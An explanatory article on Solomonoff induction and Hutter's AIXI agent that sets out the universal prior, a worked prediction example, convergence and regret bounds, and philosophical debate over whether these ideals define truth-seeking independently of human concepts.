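# Solomonoff induction and AIXI as idealized definitions of truth-seeking beyond human concepts

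## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and why might they define truth-seeking?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting any stream of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages what those programs would print next. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI uses the same weighting of programs to predict the results of its actions, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly, so they serve as definitions of perfect learning and perfect action.

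Solomonoff induction and AIXI are defined using only symbols and programs, with no reference to objects, colours, causes or people. Some researchers therefore see Solomonoff induction as a way to define what it means to approach the truth without relying on the concepts humans happen to use.

### Programs as hypotheses

The basic task is to predict the next bit from a source that emits 0s and 1s one at a time. At each step, the predictor uses everything emitted so far to assign a probability that the next symbol will be a 1. Solomonoff writes in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that almost all problems of induction can be put in the form of continuing a long sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the everyday examples of predicting tomorrow's weather, the stock market, and whether the next raven will be black. Classification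 and curve fitting also become sequence prediction once the examples are encoded as symbols.

In this theory, a hypothesis about where the data come from is a program that prints them. Solomonoff's 1986 paper *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* compares the search for such programs to Kepler's discovery of his laws, which compress Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions. One program might store the tables themselves, while another might store the laws and a few starting positions and compute the tables from them. Both reproduce the past positions perfectly, but the second program is far shorter and also predicts next year's positions.

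Comparing the lengths of programs requires a fixed language. The theory uses a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other when given the right program. Solomonoff's version has an input tape and an output tape that each move in only one direction, and a work tape that moves both ways. Since the output tape never moves back, the machine cannot retract a symbol, and extending the input can only add to what has already been printed. To measure program length, people choose one universal machine, called the reference machine, which serves as the programming language.

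The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce the object. A string of a million 1s has a low K because a very short program can print it. A string without any regularity has no description much shorter than itself. Nobody can establish that a given string lacks regularity because, as Solomonoff observed, ten more minutes of looking might reveal one.

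### The universal prior

Suppose that someone feeds the reference machine with coin tosses, writing a 1 on the input tape for heads and a 0 for tails. Most of the resulting programs do nothing of interest, but some of them print something. The probability that the output begins with a given string x is the universal prior of x, written M(x). In a formula, with U for the reference machine:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

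The sum runs over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x (the star stands for any continuation, including none). A program is minimal if dropping its last bit would leave it unable to print x. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program again with useless bits attached. The term 2 to the minus length is the chance of producing that program by coin tosses, so a ten-bit program has one chance in 1,024.

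Short programs therefore weigh more, and each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter show that this preference follows from treating all inputs alike. If every binary string of some large length L has the same weight, 2 to the minus L, then a program of n bits appears 2 to the power L − n times, once for each way of filling the remaining L − n places with bits that the machine ignores. The program's total weight is then 2 to the minus n, which does not depend on L. The shortest program for x contributes the largest term to M(x), which makes M(x) roughly equal to 2 to the minus K(x).

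Rathmanner and Hutter read this as reconciling two maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and here every program that fits them gets some weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory, and here the simplest program gets the most weight. Rathmanner and Hutter call the result a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg doubts this. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he points out that one can generate the same family of priors from inputs that are not fair coin tosses, and then the link between weight and program length disappears. In his view, the method predicts well because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in the class, and it is unclear what simplicity adds.

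Prediction needs one further step. If x is the data so far, then x1 is the same string with a 1 added, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is

$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

This is ordinary conditioning. Programs whose output doesn't match the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. The predicted probability of each continuation is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output it.

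### A worked example

A toy machine with three instructions shows how this works. The input 00 makes it print zeros forever. The input 100 makes it alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. The input 01 makes it copy all further input bits to the output, and since those bits are coin tosses, this amounts to the hypothesis that the source is a fair coin. The code lengths set the starting weights, which are 1/4 for "all zeros", 1/8 for "alternating" and 1/4 for "fair coin". The machine prints nothing for any other input.

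Now the source emits 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Data so far | All zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 01 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 0101 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 |

The first 1 eliminates "all zeros". "Alternating" predicted each of the four symbols with certainty, so it keeps its full weight of 1/8. "Fair coin" gave the string 0101 a probability of 1/16, which cuts its weight from 1/4 to 1/64. The two remaining weights add up to 9/64, and "alternating" has 8/9 of that total. "Alternating" gives a probability of 1 that the next symbol is 0, and "fair coin" gives 1/2, so the combined probability of a 0 is 8/9 + 1/18, or 17/18. "Fair coin" started with twice the weight of "alternating" but had less after two symbols, because it spread its probability evenly over all possible strings.

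On the toy machine, before any data arrive, M gives probability 1/2 to outputs that begin with 0 and 1/8 to outputs that begin with 1. These add up to only 5/8 because the other 3/8 belongs to inputs that print nothing. A probability assignment that can sum to less than one in this way is called a semimeasure. On a full universal machine, the shortfall can appear after any symbol, since a program may print for a while and then run forever without printing anything more. The rule for prediction divides by the sum of M(x0) and M(x1), which restores proper probabilities. Sterkenburg mentions several attempts to interpret the missing probability, and considers the semimeasure mainly a formal device that makes the mathematics work.

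Researchers in this field usually compare predictors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The losses for successive symbols add up to the loss for the whole string. M gave 0101 a probability of 9/64, so its total loss is about 2.83 bits (this counts the missing probability against it). A predictor that had given alternation a probability of 1 would have had zero loss, and the difference between the two losses is M's regret. However long the alternation continues, that regret will never exceed three bits, the length of the program "alternating", because that program keeps its weight of 1/8 and so M always gives the data at least 1/8 of the probability that the program does.

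This last property, dominance, also holds in the full theory. For every rival predictor in a very wide class, which includes both random and deterministic sources, there is some fixed fraction such that M gives every string at least that fraction of the probability the rival gives it. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a second way to construct M, which adds up all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor because, as in the fair coin example above, a deterministic machine that copies random input behaves exactly like a random source.

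### From categories to programs

In 1956 and 1957, Solomonoff wrote reports on what he called an inductive inference machine, which was to "operate as human beings seem to". It would sort events into categories that had been useful in the past, combine these into new categories, test the new ones by how well they predicted, and repeat the process. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he worked full time from about 1958 at the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military. His preliminary report of 1960 replaced the categories with programs, given as inputs to a universal Turing machine.

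Solomonoff published the full theory four years later in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The paper presented four models of induction, one of which assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that produce them. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971 with the framework of semimeasures that the field still uses. Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 had independently arrived at the idea of measuring complexity by the shortest program. In 1978 Solomonoff credited Levin with the dominance inequality and used it to derive a limit on the total error of the predictions.

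Solomonoff named the philosopher Rudolf Carnap as one of his influences. Carnap spent decades on a logic that would compute how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, traces this line of work back to Leibniz and quotes Carnap on its limits. In 1966 Carnap granted that no machine could invent a theory to explain its observations, because that takes creative ingenuity. He thought a machine could at most rate a hypothesis it was given. In theory, Solomonoff's scheme doesn't need anyone to invent hypotheses, because its list of all programs includes every computable hypothesis from the start and gives each one a weight, even those scientists haven't thought of yet.

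### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction covers prediction but not action. An agent also has to choose actions, which affect what it will observe. Decision theory explains how to act when the true probabilities of the environment are known, and Solomonoff's theory explains how to predict when they are unknown. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) combines the two by using Solomonoff's predictions in place of the unknown probabilities. The resulting agent is now known as AIXI.

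At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation together with a reward, which is a number. Hutter's rule for choosing the action at step k fits on one line. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reproduces it in full. With each observation and its reward joined into a single percept e, it reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\,\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

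In the formula, a stands for an action, r for the reward contained in a percept, and m for the last step that the agent plans for. The subscript 1:m means steps 1 through m. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior, adapted to environments. Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length. Programs that contradict the agent's history so far contribute nothing. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The remaining symbols represent alternately choosing the best action and averaging over what the environment may return, in the order in which these events will happen. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares this to a chess program alternating between its own best move and the opponent's reply.

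Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the history, one of three bits (weight 1/8) and one of five (weight 1/32). Under the three-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives none. Under the five-bit program, left gives none and right gives 3. Left scores 1 × 1/8, or 4/32, and right scores 3 × 1/32, or 3/32, so AIXI presses left. If the five-bit program gave 5 for the right button instead, right would score 5/32 and AIXI would press it, even though that program is less likely to be correct.

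Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and describes the theory as parameter-free. The parameter-free claim is slightly overstated, because the 2012 survey leaves open which reference machine to use, within reason, and how long a lifetime to plan for. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the theory only "nearly" parameter-free.

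Both ideals place the learner outside the world it observes. In Solomonoff induction, the predictions do not affect which symbols the source emits. AIXI's actions do change its environment, but the two interact only through actions and percepts, and nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that real learners, by contrast, are parts of their environments, which may contain other agents much like them, and that the worlds AIXI considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI.

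### Truth without a vocabulary

These definitions suggest that a learner approaches the truth about a source when its probabilities for what comes next converge on the source's own. Solomonoff induction does this, with probability one, for every source that a computer could simulate, without being told what kinds of things exist. Programs that compute with something like planets gain weight if that concept helps to predict the data, but if a structure that no human has a word for predicts better, programs that use it gain the weight instead. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of pi. A person would find the pattern very hard to spot, but a short program can print the sequence, and M comes to predict it.

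The same construction suggests that human concepts could not do much better. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an online encyclopedia entry, notes that the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader, looking at the same 1s and 0s and trying to predict them. The copy is a very long program, so it starts with a tiny weight. If a person's way of predicting is computable, Solomonoff induction makes at most a bounded amount of extra error compared with that person, whatever concepts the person uses.

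This claim goes against what Sterkenburg describes as the Bayesian establishment view, that people can use reason to work out how to revise their beliefs but not where to begin. On that view, every starting point builds in assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. The "no free lunch" principle in machine learning is similar, in that any learning method that succeeds somewhere must fail somewhere else. However, in their standard textbook, which Sterkenburg quotes, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. The proposed way around the objection is to consider only what is computable, and much of the dispute is about whether that restriction is an assumption about the world.

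The case also depends heavily on equating truth with good prediction. In an earlier paper, Li and Vitanyi distinguish inferring a general law from the broader task of re-assigning credibility to laws. Solomonoff induction does the latter and never declares one theory true. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, writing that people find models satisfying but that only predictions matter to someone who has to make decisions. Solomonoff argued more bluntly, in the abstract of a 1997 paper, that the only question to ask of his method is whether it gives good probabilities for future events, and that its agreement with human intuitions about induction is a side issue. Someone who wants to know what the world is made of, and not just what it will do next, can fairly object that this replaces their question with a different one.

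AIXI fits this account of truth-seeking less well than Solomonoff induction because its goal is reward. It learns about its environment only as far as learning increases its expected reward. But AIXI can act to gather data, while Solomonoff induction uses whatever data it is given.

### An ideal as a measuring rod

The usual argument for studying an ideal that nobody can run is that it helps people understand what their working methods are approximating. Solomonoff made this argument in 1997, when he wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for M, "can serve as a kind of 'Gold standard' for inductive systems". Rathmanner and Hutter adopt the phrase and draw a comparison with chess. Searching the tree of all possible moves to the end of every game would give perfect play. The tree is far too large to search, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching small parts of it with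 good shortcuts. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the chess tree is finite and a big enough computer could finish searching it, whereas no computer can finish calculating M. They reply that for practical purposes it makes little difference whether a calculation is too large to finish or impossible in principle. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter likewise presents AIXI as the standard that practical general-purpose AI programs should aim for.

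The most prominent recent use of AIXI is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter. The paper asks how AI might develop after it reaches the level of a typical human. It counts a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Such systems may differ greatly from what current trends suggest, but AIXI offers another way to study them, by starting from a theoretical upper limit. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, and the paper treats it as the endpoint of a scale that includes humans, present-day AI and any future superintelligence.

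AIXI's top score means that it earns the most reward on average under the universal prior, not in every environment. A specialized learner, such as a large neural network, may well beat it on a particular set of tests, and the guarantee applies only as the tests grow broader. Since AIXI is a learning method, it is fair to compare it with a network's architecture and training procedure. To compare it with a finished model, one would first have to give AIXI all the data the model was trained on.

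Genewein and colleagues also concede that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not alone show how to build an engine. They add that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one.

Sterkenburg argues that there is no universal prediction method. Such a method, he says, should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method meets both requirements. Supporters of Solomonoff induction say that it comes as close as possible. Sterkenburg replies that if both requirements are necessary, coming close is not enough.

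## In what sense do its predictions approach the truth?

The main guarantees for Solomonoff induction follow from dominance, which has a short proof. M is a weighted sum over hypotheses. If ν is one of these hypotheses and w is its starting weight, then the sum M(x) contains the term w times ν(x), and none of the other terms is negative. So for every string x,

$$M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a limit on regret:

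$$-\log M(x) - \bigl(-\log \nu(x)\bigr) \le \log\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is M's total log loss on x minus ν's. Sterkenburg gives essentially this proof. It assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the limit holds even if an opponent who knows M picks every symbol to make M predict badly.

If each hypothesis ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), M's total log loss can exceed ν's by at most K(ν) bits. (Other versions of M add a constant to this limit.) For example, if a forecasting method fits in a 10,000-bit program, its total log loss can be lower than M's by at most about 10,000 bits, however many predictions they make. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.01 bits per prediction. There is no limit on how much lower M's total log loss can be than the method's.

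The limit stays constant only because each hypothesis has a positive weight. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin. No single bias then has a positive weight, and the limit gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. M avoids this because there are only as many computable hypotheses as there are whole numbers, so each can have a positive weight.

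### From regret to convergence

Regret only compares M with other predictors. To connect it with the truth, Solomonoff assumed that the data come from a source, μ, whose probabilities a computer can calculate. M includes every computable hypothesis, so it includes μ, and the regret bound applies. In natural logarithms, M's total regret against μ is at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ).

The next step is to split this total into the regrets at single steps and to average each one over the symbols that μ might produce. On a lucky run, M can have a lower log loss than the true probabilities. On average it can't. The expected regret at a single step is zero if M and μ give the next symbol the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a source of 0s and 1s, it is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities.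 The expected divergences add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, so the expected squared differences add up to at most half of that:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

This is Solomonoff's bound. **E** is the average over the data that μ might produce, and x_{<t} is the sequence of symbols before step t. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) write the right-hand side as ½ ln(1/w), which is the same when w = 2^(−K(μ)). Rathmanner and Hutter's version is twice as large because it sums the errors on both possible symbols.

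The sum has infinitely many nonnegative terms but a finite total, so with probability one the differences between M's probabilities for the next symbol and the true ones shrink to zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

For a source with a K of 1,000 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 347. Each step at which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700 over infinite time. A single run is also unlikely to exceed such bounds by much. Hutter and Muchnik measure the gap between two predictions by a related quantity, the squared Hellinger distance. Its expected total for this source is at most 693, and they show that the total has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of exceeding 713.

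### A source of 1,000 bits

The guarantee is easiest to see for a source with no randomness. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints one fixed, endless sequence, and someone always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever a guess is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual bit held at most half of the remaining weight, and all the others drop out, so the remaining weight falls by at least half. The weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2 to the minus 1,000, because the program that prints the sequence never drops out. The weight can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so there can be at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

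*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the probabilities M gives to the wrong bit at each step add up to at most K ln 2, or 693 here. M guesses wrong only when it gives the wrong bit a probability of at least one half, so it can make at most twice 693, or 1,386, wrong guesses. This is the limit of about 1.4 times the program's length in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and it is a little looser than the limit from halving. If a shorter program prints the same sequence, the limit is proportionally lower, but no algorithm can find the best limit in general because K is uncomputable.

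The bound does not determine when the wrong guesses happen. A program of 1,000 bits could print zeros for 10<sup>100</sup> steps and then switch to the digits of pi. M would predict almost all of the zeros with near certainty, and its record before the switch would look like perfect convergence even though some of the errors were still to come.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a result for individual steps. If the source has emitted only 1s, M's probability for a 0 after n of them is roughly 2 to the minus K(n). This probability shrinks in the long run, but not smoothly. The number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than a patternless number such as 837,416, so a program that switches to 0 after a million 1s is shorter than one that switches after 837,416. M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after a million 1s than after 837,416. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd, but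 see some validity in being "cautious" of simple numbers.

When the source is random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will guess wrong, and the question becomes how many more errors M makes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's theorem didn't settle this satisfactorily, and supplies a bound on the difference. In the form that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives, the expected number of extra errors is at most

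$$K(\mu)\ln 4 + \sqrt{2\,E\,K(\mu)\ln 16}$$

where E is the expected number of errors made by someone who knows μ. Take K(μ) to be 1,000 again. If the informed predictor makes a million errors, M makes at most about 76,000 more, or 7.6%. If the informed predictor makes ten billion, M makes at most about 7.4 million more, which is less than a tenth of one percent. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound of the same kind for decisions in which some errors cost more than others, such as missing a cancer and ordering an unnecessary test.

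### Predictions about the whole future

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions of the entire future, not just the next symbol. Suppose that one probability assignment gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under a second. If the data come from the second, then with probability one the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Dominance ensures that M meets the theorem's condition for every computable source, and Sterkenburg uses the theorem to prove that M's predictions converge.

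Agreement about the next symbol alone is much weaker than agreement about the whole future. For example, if a source emits only 1s, a predictor could give the nth symbol a probability of 1 − 1/(n+1) of being a 1. Its error on the next symbol shrinks to zero, but it always gives a probability of zero to the 1s continuing forever, because the product of these probabilities is zero. M's probability for that event approaches one as more 1s appear.

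Rathmanner and Hutter apply the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to the old philosophical problem of how seeing black ravens can support the claim that all ravens are black. If a computable process determines which objects people observe, and it never produces a raven of another colour, then M's probability that no such raven will ever appear tends to one. The objects don't have to be a random sample. However, the theorem gives no rate for this convergence, whereas Solomonoff's bound limits the total error on single symbols.

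Blackwell and Dubins described their theorem as a result about the merging of opinions. If two people start with different probabilities but agree on what is possible, each is certain that their probabilities will converge given enough data. Sterkenburg notes that the same seems to hold for two universal priors based on different reference machines, though he finds it unclear what "certain" should mean for a semimeasure, whose probabilities don't add up to one.

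### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes between reliability and optimality. M is reliable in that its predictions converge on the true probabilities if the source is computable. It is optimal in that its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, whatever the source. Reliability is the stronger claim about truth, but it depends on the assumption that the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

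Optimality can be useful even when every hypothesis is false. Sterkenburg considers a mixture of hypotheses that each treat the data as tosses of a coin with some fixed bias, when in fact each symbol depends on the one before. The hypothesis with the right long-run frequency of 1s may still predict quite well. A mixture that includes it will do almost as well, since the regret bound holds whether or not any of the hypotheses is true.

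He compares this with an argument that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made in the 1930s. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work, but he wanted to show that it succeeds if any method does. He likened us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels out a path with his stick. The man doesn't know where the path goes, and it may lead him over a cliff, but if he can get out at all, he will do it by feeling his way along the path.

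Reichenbach's method was to expect future symbols to appear with the frequency observed so far. This rule will find the limiting frequency of 1s if there is one, and no rule can find a limit that doesn't exist. But infinitely many other rules would find the limit too. Other methods can also perfectly predict some sequences that have no limiting frequency, such as a single 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on. The share of 1s in this sequence swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so the estimate from Reichenbach's rule never settles. But a very short program prints the sequence, and M soon predicts it well.

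Reichenbach replied that if another method keeps succeeding, we can infer by induction that it will continue to succeed. He never worked this idea out, and Sterkenburg doubts that it can rescue the original rule. But M can be read as working in much this way, since it treats each hypothesis as a competing forecaster and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. On the optimality reading, M does well whenever any computable predictor does. This is closer to what Reichenbach wanted than his own rule was, except that M is not computable and so isn't a method people could use.

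Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a similar argument in defence of Solomonoff induction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that no predictor beats every other mathematically definable predictor, since some have the answers built in, such as next year's sports results. But they prove that a rival can do better than Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data.

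Optimality alone is a weak sense of approaching the truth. If every computable predictor does badly on a data stream, M can do badly on it too without violating the regret bound. The bound then guarantees only that no computable predictor predicts much better than M.

### Where convergence fails

Even when the source is computable, M's probabilities can stay far from the true ones in relative terms. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that emits a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and has a 45% chance of never emitting one. As long as only 0s appear, M's probability for a 1 falls no faster than about 1/n², so it is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The difference between the two probabilities still goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but the growing relative error would matter to someone who needs the exact odds of a rare disaster that has never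 happened.

Convergence is also guaranteed only with probability one, so it can fail on some sequences. When the source is a fair coin, every individual infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any one of them. The regret bound applies to every sequence, but it limits only a running total. M can predict worse than the true probabilities at some steps and better at others, so the total can stay within the limit even if the individual predictions never converge. The proof of convergence rules this out only on average, because the expected regret at each step is never negative.

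Researchers hoped that the exceptions would all be sequences atypical of the source. A typical sequence is usually defined as one that is Martin-Löf random, meaning that it passes every statistical test a computer could carry out, such as a check that its long-run frequencies are right. Equivalently, M's total log loss on the sequence never falls more than some constant below that of the true source. By dominance, it can't rise more than a constant above it either. Since the two totals stay within a constant of each other, it seemed natural that the predictions would converge as well.

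The standard textbook by Li and Vitányi contained a proof that the predictions converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* reports that the proof had a gap that cannot be repaired, because Hutter and Muchnik found a universal prior and a random sequence for which the claim is false. The source in their example is a fair coin, and the sequence is roughly the first random sequence in alphabetical order. Its special position allowed them to construct a semimeasure ν that predicts the 0 with certainty wherever the sequence has a 0 followed by a 1, although the true probability is one half. At each of these places, ν still gives the string so far at least a quarter of the probability that the fair coin gives it.

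Mixing some of ν into any universal prior M gives another universal prior, M′, because M′ still gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability M gives it. Each time the sequence reaches a 0 followed by a 1, ν has enough weight to raise M′'s probability for the 0 above M's by at least some fixed amount. This happens infinitely often, so the predictions of M and M′ never converge on each other, and at least one of the two fails to converge on one half. Sterkenburg uses this construction to show that for every reference machine there is another one, and a sequence on which the predictions of the two universal priors never converge, even though both priors may have assigned probability 1 to convergence.

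The exceptional sequences together have probability zero, so nobody will encounter one by tossing coins, and they barely weaken the guarantee in practice. They matter more for the idea that M defines the approach to truth, because people observe only one history of the world, and the theorem holds for almost all histories without identifying the exceptions.

Hutter and Muchnik constructed another predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable source, but it is not universal, because it mixes a narrower class of hypotheses and does not dominate all the semimeasures that M does. They left open whether some universal priors also converge on all of these sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a rule that predicts at each step with a single computable hypothesis instead of a mixture, and the sum of its squared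 errors is finite on every random sequence.

### Accurate predictions without one true program

The predictions can converge without nearly all the weight going to the single best prediction method. In general, the weight doesn't concentrate this way even after a great deal of data, though Solomonoff speculated in 1964 that it would.

Infinitely many programs print the binary digits of pi, some by different formulas and some with useless extra instructions. If the data are these digits, M's weight concentrates on this group as a whole as they come in, and its predictions become accurate. But every program in the group predicts the data correctly, so their relative weights never change. A program 20 bits longer than the shortest one always has about a millionth of the shortest one's weight. Two of these programs may describe quite different mechanisms, yet M weights one more heavily than the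 other only because of its length.

Two hypotheses whose predictions differ only temporarily can also both retain weight indefinitely. Suppose a coin has always been fair under one hypothesis, while under another it favoured heads for the first ten tosses and has been fair since. The first ten tosses shift some weight from one hypothesis to the other, but later tosses can't distinguish them.

If the source is random, there may be no true program to find. In the toy machine described earlier, "fair coin" was the instruction 01 followed by endless random bits. Each complete input prints one fixed sequence, and the data rule out nearly all of these inputs as they arrive. The remaining inputs all begin with 01 and a copy of the data so far, and they cover every possible continuation. Together they give the correct probability of one half for the next symbol, although each predicts it with certainty.

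An odder obstacle arises when the hypotheses are semimeasures instead of programs. Hutter and Muchnik note that the mixture M belongs to the class it sums over, so M is itself one of the hypotheses, with some starting weight w. After data x, its weight is w times M(x), divided by the total, which is also M(x), so it stays at w whatever the data. The weight of the true source can therefore never rise above 1 − w, even as M's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

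## Is the definition free of human concepts?

Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists five ingredients of Solomonoff's theory: Occam's razor, Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits, Bayes's rule for revising probabilities, the universal Turing machine, and Kolmogorov complexity. None of these involves concepts such as objects, causes or species. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg 2016) compares the theory with Carnap's inductive logic, which requires someone to first choose a language with words such as "raven" and "black". Solomonoff induction uses programs instead, and nobody has to specify what they are about.

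A concept can enter the definition only as part of a program, and it raises that program's weight only if it saves more bits of log loss than it adds in length. This rule applies whether or not any human language has a word for the concept. Suppose it takes 500 bits of code to keep track of planets, and doing so saves a tenth of a bit per symbol. The program with planets starts with 2<sup>−500</sup> times the weight of the same program without them. After 5,000 symbols the two weights are equal, and after 6,000 the program with planets has 2<sup>100</sup> times the weight of the other.

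The claim that the definition is free of human concepts seems to hold for the hypotheses, but people still make several decisions before the first symbol arrives.

### Sensors, codes and scores

Someone has to choose the instruments that supply M's data. The convergence theorem concerns the source of the symbols M receives, which is the world together with whatever records it. Given a thermometer in one garden, M comes to predict its readings, including those that are too high because the sun is on it. M learns about the wind only so far as wind changes the readings. People also tend to build instruments around human interests, such as cameras that record the light human eyes can see. Text is an extreme case because it is already divided into human categories, and the short programs that predict it well would probably have to contain many of those categories.

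M is also computed from the record as given, whether or not the record is accurate. In an essay for the online journal Glass Bead, the philosopher Reza Negarestani raises this objection to theories of induction in general. He argues that people who worry about whether past patterns will continue usually assume that their information about the past is accurate. He cites Bertrand Russell's example of a world that sprang into being five minutes ago, whose people remember a past that never happened. For Solomonoff induction the difficulty is more mundane, since M will learn to predict an edited log if someone edits the log.

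Someone then has to encode the readings as bits, and even their order is a choice. Sterkenburg notes that if four of eight birds are black, Carnap's logic treats this as one fact, that four individuals in a sample of eight have the property. Solomonoff induction might receive 00001111 or 10101010, and should presumably predict differently after each.

An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much a code can matter. Call an emerald "grue" if someone first observes it before 2050 and it is green, or first observes it later and it is blue. Suppose people find n emeralds before 2050, all green. Their record is a row of n 1s whether they write 1 for green and 0 for any other colour, or 1 for grue and 0 for anything else. M therefore predicts another 1 under either code, which means a green emerald in 2050 under the first and a blue one under the second. Goodman concluded that people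 expect green emeralds because "green" is entrenched in their language and "grue" is not.

The grue code does limited damage because a short program can translate one code into the other. If the first emerald of 2050 is green, the people using the grue code write a 0, to which M had given a probability of roughly 2 to the minus K(n). For a patternless n of around a million, M might lose about 25 bits on that symbol. After a few more green emeralds, M will predict 0s. In general, if a program can translate between two codes in both directions as the data arrive, switching codes changes M's total log loss by at most a constant, so the choice of code raises the same difficulty as the choice of programming language. Codes that discard information do more harm. If a clerk rounds every temperature to a whole degree, M will never learn to predict tenths of a degree, no matter how long the record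 is.

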